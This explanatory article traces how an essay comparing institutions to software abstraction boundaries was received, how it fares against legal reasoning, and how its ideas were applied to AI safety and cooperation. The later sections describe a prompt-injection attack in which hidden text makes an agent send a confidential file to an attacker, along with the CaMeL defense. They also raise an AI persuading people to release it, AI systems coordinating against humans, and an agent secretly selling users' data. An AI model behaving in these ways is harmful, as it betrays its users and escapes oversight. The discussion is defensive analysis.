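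Lewin thought Austrian scholars should pursue the comparison with computing. In Liberty Matters, however, he doubted that Lachmann's theory of institutions would get much more attention, since Austrians mostly turn to Hayek on that subject. He found it curious that Lachmann's two essays on institutions never mention Hayek, and he had heard from two sources that Lachmann disliked Hayek's later work on the subject. There is little sign that Lachmann wanted the two theories to fit together, though Tulloh and Miller may be right that they do.

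### What economists made of it

Few economists have discussed the essay in print. Baetjer (2008) reviewed High's volume for *The Review of Austrian Economics*, and the foreword to the reissue quotes the review's "Lavoie principle", that riches emerge in interplay. The principle is about Lavoie's work as a whole, and Baetjer was not an outsider, since he had written "High-Tech Hayekians" with Lavoie and Tulloh. The foreword also has a paragraph on the essay, which discusses the comparison with property and law. Risser's 2020 review of High's volume has a paragraph on the essay too. Risser credits Lavoie with the underlying intuition and presents the boundary as a reusable solution to coordination problems, but doesn't discuss property, contract or authority.

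RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists one article that cites High's volume, written by High. The index will miss citations by programmers, who have used the essay more than economists have. Still, no economist in these reviews tested the legal side of the argument, so its weaknesses have had little scrutiny.

### Interpreting laws and running code

As long as nobody disputes who owns the oven, property does for the baker what encapsulation does for an object. A program can make intrusion impossible, while the law can only punish it, but this difference matters little because the baker needs only a reasonable expectation that people will stay out. The parallel is sound for most dealings, since most don't involve a dispute over ownership.

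The comparison between property and software gets weaker at the edges of what people own. A baker's oven may warm the wine in a merchant's cellar next door, although she has never set foot there. Software has similar problems. A program can sometimes work out another program's secrets from how long that program takes to respond, and Miller and Shapiro expressly leave such side channels out of their model. Miller also concedes that a provider's other clients can slow its service almost to nothing without breaking any rule. The programmers' model sets these cases aside, but a court has to decide whether the baker or the wine merchant must give way.

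Courts also make exceptions that no owner has agreed to. In American common law, a sailor caught in a storm may tie up at a stranger's dock but must pay for any damage. In an object-capability system, the sailor would need a reference to the dock, and the owner would have had to think of storms in advance. This is the difference conceded in 2005, and here it is an advantage for the law. Because judges can respond to what nobody foresaw, legislators and people signing contracts can leave much unspecified. But anyone planning around a vague clause has to guess how a judge will read it, and an interface is supposed to make that kind of knowledge about other people unnecessary.

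A program can also have an answer for every case, for example by refusing any request it doesn't recognize, but that would leave the sailor in the storm. Running code doesn't end interpretation either. *Norms, Institutions, and Digital Veils of Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that organizations governed by software protocols have unusually complete rules but still meet shocks the rules don't cover, and then depend on their users' norms. Tan's more ambitious *Institutions under composition* (2022) uses game theory to analyze how contracts, courts and digital platforms fit together, which makes courts part of what the theory has to explain.

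A more serious problem with comparing law to a programming language is that people can change the law they live under, while a program can't change the rules of the language it is written in. A baker who loses to the wine merchant can appeal, and if she wins, the ruling may change what every other oven owner is allowed to do. She can also lobby with other bakers for a new statute. People are always revising property and contract law in these ways, often for their own advantage, and Tulloh and Miller's layers don't account for this.

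## Applying the idea to cooperation among people and AI agents, 2017 to 2026

Miller's work on requests and authority first dealt with people and ordinary programs. In 2017 he, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann applied it to machines that might become more capable than people. Their paper, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, discusses how a society could survive such machines without putting anyone in sole charge of them. Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, and Duettmann later became its chief executive.

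They were responding mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that a single AI system might suddenly outstrip all others and take control. In their account, Bostrom wants designers to prepare for this by giving the system the right goal. They reply that designers with enough control to choose its goal should also be able to stop it from taking over. In their view, it would be better to spread the technology among many owners with different purposes, who could keep one another in check. They compare the search for the right goal to the old question of who should rule, which Karl Popper thought political philosophers were wrong to ask.

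This reply assumes that the two kinds of control go together, but they may not. A company might be able to train a system to pursue a particular goal but be unable to make its rivals share their technology or slow down.

### Where the essay appears

The 2017 paper cites a 2016 conference talk by Miller and Tulloh for the view that a civilization consists largely of people and programs making requests of one another. It also takes from the talk six ways for a client to get a request carried out as intended. The client can choose whom to ask, examine how they work, limit what they can do, explain the request well, reward good work and monitor the results. Limiting what they can do is the principle of least authority, and abstraction boundaries play a role in explaining the request well. The paper doesn't cite *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries*.

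Peterson and colleagues think that each of the six can be broken when used alone, and that a client should combine them so that they cover each other's weaknesses. For example, withholding the house key doesn't stop a courier from stealing a valuable parcel, but payment on delivery and a public record of past deliveries make theft less tempting.

The essay appears in Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, a book that Duettmann, Miller and Peterson published in 2022. The online chapter *Skim the Manual* cites the essay in a note to a remark that people rely heavily on informal, everyday institutions as well as traditional ones. The chapter also retells the post office example, this time with a customer handing a parcel to a clerk.

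Duettmann later posted a revised version of the book online and described it as "much simplified" (Duettmann, 2024, *Gaming the Future*). The chapter posted in January 2025 (Duettmann, 2025, *Skim the Manual*) keeps the post office example almost word for word but doesn't name the essay.

### Alignment as secure cooperation

Alignment usually means making an AI system's goals match people's goals. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson treat it partly as a problem of secure cooperation, in which people and AI systems with different goals need safe ways to deal with one another.

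Their starting point is consent. Suppose Alice proposes a change that would leave her 10 better off and Bob 2 worse off. The total rises by 8, but Bob will resist, and if he expects Alice to go ahead anyway, he may attack first. A change that leaves Alice 3 better off and Bob 1 better off adds only 4 to the total, but both have a reason to agree to it. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. The Foresight Institute chapter adds that very different minds may have no common unit for comparing gains. Nobody could then calculate these totals, but each side could still accept or refuse an offer.

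The chapter defines consent for an AI system as simply responding according to its own internal logic. This is a weak standard, because a shopkeeper who opens the till at gunpoint also meets it. To rule out threats, people first need to agree on what counts as interference. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson accept this in part. They consider a person's body non-negotiable, but think everything beyond it, including property, depends on negotiated conventions.

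Least authority limits what can go wrong after someone agrees to a request. The three authors illustrate it with a courier who receives a parcel but not the house key. Similarly, an AI agent that books train tickets could receive a payment code good for one ticket up to a fixed price, instead of the password to its user's bank account. The user would then have less need to know the agent's goals.

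A stable interface also lets both sides improve independently. The ticket buyer can switch to a better agent without changing how she asks for a ticket, and the agent's maker can improve it without consulting her. Duettmann expects selection to work on both sides of the boundary, as people keep the services that suit them and drop the rest. But people can select only for what they notice, so an agent that reliably finds cheap tickets and secretly sells its users' travel plans would do well.

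The post office example fits AI least well on motives. Both versions of the chapter state that the main obstacle at the counter, as in a program, is scattered knowledge rather than conflict of interest. The revised version adds that every line of code serves the program's overall interests. Setting conflict of interest aside is reasonable for a clerk and a customer, who both want the parcel to arrive, but people who worry about advanced AI are worried about a provider with different goals. The chapter's answer to the knowledge problem is therefore only part of what Duettmann, Miller and Peterson need, and most of the protection has to come from incentives, monitoring and limits on authority.

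### Two meanings of "boundary"

Duettmann has also pointed out parallels between object-capability security and other AI safety work on respecting boundaries, though the word has a different meaning there. The researcher Andrew Critch uses it for an approximate causal separation between two regions, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or the firewall around an office network. Respecting a boundary means affecting what is inside only through channels that the party inside has opened. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposes a safety standard under which an AI system would protect the boundaries of sentient beings and prevent catastrophes, without trying to bring about the best possible world.

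A house with a letterbox has both kinds of boundary. The walls are a boundary in Critch's sense, and the letterbox is a channel that the resident has opened. The abstraction boundary is the postal interface, which includes a promise of delivery. A carrier who throws the letters away breaks that promise without violating the walls, while one who climbs in through a window to deliver a letter violates the walls even though the promise is kept. Under davidad's proposal, an AI system would protect the house from intruders even if nobody ever wrote to the residents.

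Tulloh and Miller compare encapsulation in programming to private property, and abstraction to secondary institutions. Critch's boundaries are closer to the first pair. Duettmann leaves open how to extend Critch's formal definition to protocols such as programming interfaces and verbal consent. Until someone extends it, a result about one kind of boundary may not hold for the other.

### A test of least authority

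Companies now let AI agents read email and spend money for their users, so researchers can test some of these ideas. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to find Bob's address in meeting notes and send him a document. If an attacker has added instructions to the notes, the agent may send a confidential file to the attacker instead.

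Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to open the notes, find the address, fetch the document and send it. The second reads the notes and picks out the address, but it can't use tools, so hidden instructions can't make it send anything. The attacker could still put a false address in the notes. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels against a security policy before every action. The policy might require the user's approval before a confidential file goes to an address that came from the notes.

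Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as managing email, bank accounts and travel bookings. It completed 77 percent of the tasks with a guarantee that the security policies held, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The design comes from established computer security techniques, including access control and tracking information through a program, and doesn't depend on the essay or its economics. The result is good evidence that limiting an agent's authority can work against outside attackers. It is weaker evidence about an agent with bad goals of its own, because CaMeL relies on the first model to write a program that faithfully carries out the user's request.

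Even a modest loss of performance may discourage people from using such a system. Peterson and colleagues report that software security measures rarely spread if they cost even 3 percent more than insecure alternatives. CaMeL completed about 8 percent fewer tasks than the undefended system, though the 3 percent figure refers to running costs rather than tasks completed.

A well-designed limit can hold even against a more capable attacker. Peterson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of its security. The proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as the hardware behaves as the designers assumed. But an AI system could instead persuade somebody with the necessary authority to let it out. Peterson and colleagues don't rule this out, but they doubt that people are so gullible. Their doubt is hard to share, since people give their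 passwords to ordinary fraudsters every day.

### When people have nothing to trade

People can bargain with an AI system only if they have something of value to it. Peterson and colleagues concede that civilization serves people's interests only while they can offer skills or capital in exchange, and they expect human skills to lose nearly all their value once machines surpass people. But they argue that such an economy would also grow extremely fast, so even a small amount of capital could support its owner. If the economy doubled every month and the owner's investments kept pace, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year.

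Many people have no capital, so Peterson and colleagues revive a proposal by Drexler called Inheritance Day. Everybody alive on a chosen day would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of each share would stay in trust for a time, so that inexperienced owners couldn't lose everything at once. Peterson and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be.

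A bigger difficulty is that property is worth little if a much stronger party can take it. Peterson and colleagues rely on the many AI systems to restrain one another, since most would gain if agreements hold. They add that civilization has survived large corporations and states, which they regard as superintelligences. But corporations and states consist of people and need their cooperation, and AI systems might not need that cooperation. AI systems could also respect one another's property and ignore everybody else's, much as European settlers often honored one another's land titles but not those of the people already living there. Separate systems may also find ways to communicate and act together.

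### Harm through permitted requests

Least authority controls each request, but harm can come from a series of requests that the rules allow. Peterson and colleagues give the example of The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run programs and record the results. In 2016, attackers used a bug in the fund's program to withdraw about $60 million. Ethereum worked as designed, and the fund's code allowed the withdrawals.

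Ethereum's participants then adopted a new version of the system in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a "terrible precedent", because Ethereum's founding promise was that nobody could override the code. The participants acted much as a court does, deciding that the written rules had failed to express what the investors meant and changing the outcome.

An interface also doesn't supply good goals. Peterson and colleagues consider this an advantage, since philosophers have disagreed about good goals for thousands of years and a safety plan shouldn't have to wait for them to agree. They would aim to avoid the worst outcomes, as the framers of the US Constitution tried above all to prevent tyranny. This makes sense if the main danger is concentrated power, but it is less reassuring when one client can do enormous damage with an ordinary service. For example, a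 laboratory that makes DNA to order should care whether a customer is developing a vaccine or a weapon, but one purpose of an abstraction boundary is to hide the client's reasons.

For weapons of this kind, Peterson and colleagues suggest automated monitoring that would reveal information to people only when it met criteria agreed in advance. Their precedent is ThinThread, an experimental surveillance program at the US National Security Agency that encrypted data about individuals and let officials read it only if a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled the program shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001. With a similar system, laboratories could keep most customers' reasons private and still catch some dangerous orders. The monitors would have to compare orders across all the laboratories, because a careful attacker might split an order among several so that no single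 part looked suspicious.

### Agents that can interpret a request

Miller and his co-authors conceded in 2005 that programs can't improvise as people can. AI agents have narrowed this difference. If Claire asks an agent to get a card to her mother by Friday and the postal staff go on strike, the agent may be able to read about the strike and book a courier. Interfaces for such agents can leave more unspecified, as a bakery's lease does.

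It is also harder to decide in advance how much authority the agent needs. If Claire lets it buy only a stamp, it can't get around the strike, but if she gives it enough authority to deal with any problem, she has in effect handed over the house key. CaMeL's design mostly favors security over improvisation, because the first model writes its program before any of the untrusted text has been read. It therefore has trouble with requests such as "do what this email asks", where the right plan depends on the email's contents.

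Agents that can interpret and negotiate might also reduce the need for common interfaces. A note in the Foresight Institute chapter gives an example in which the clerk at the parcel counter has a car for sale and the customer wants one just like it. They never find out, because they talk only about the parcel. AI agents could look for matches like this and draw up a private agreement for each one. If each agreement takes almost no effort to make, a common interface saves much less work. People would still want standard services for dealings they don't have time to check, since a private agreement between two agents may contain terms that neither owner has read.

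AI could also make new shared institutions cheaper to try. In a 2025 comment on Duettmann's revised chapter, Nathan Helm-Burger suggested using AI to speed up the design and adoption of systems of voluntary agreement. Language models could explain a proposed agreement to each person and answer their questions, which would be far too expensive with human advisers. Helm-Burger thought the hardest part would be getting enough people to join in time. Another reader replied that they were already building a "negotiable society of digital twins" based on Duettmann's work. Better explanations would help people judge a new arrangement but wouldn't solve the problem of getting everybody to switch together.
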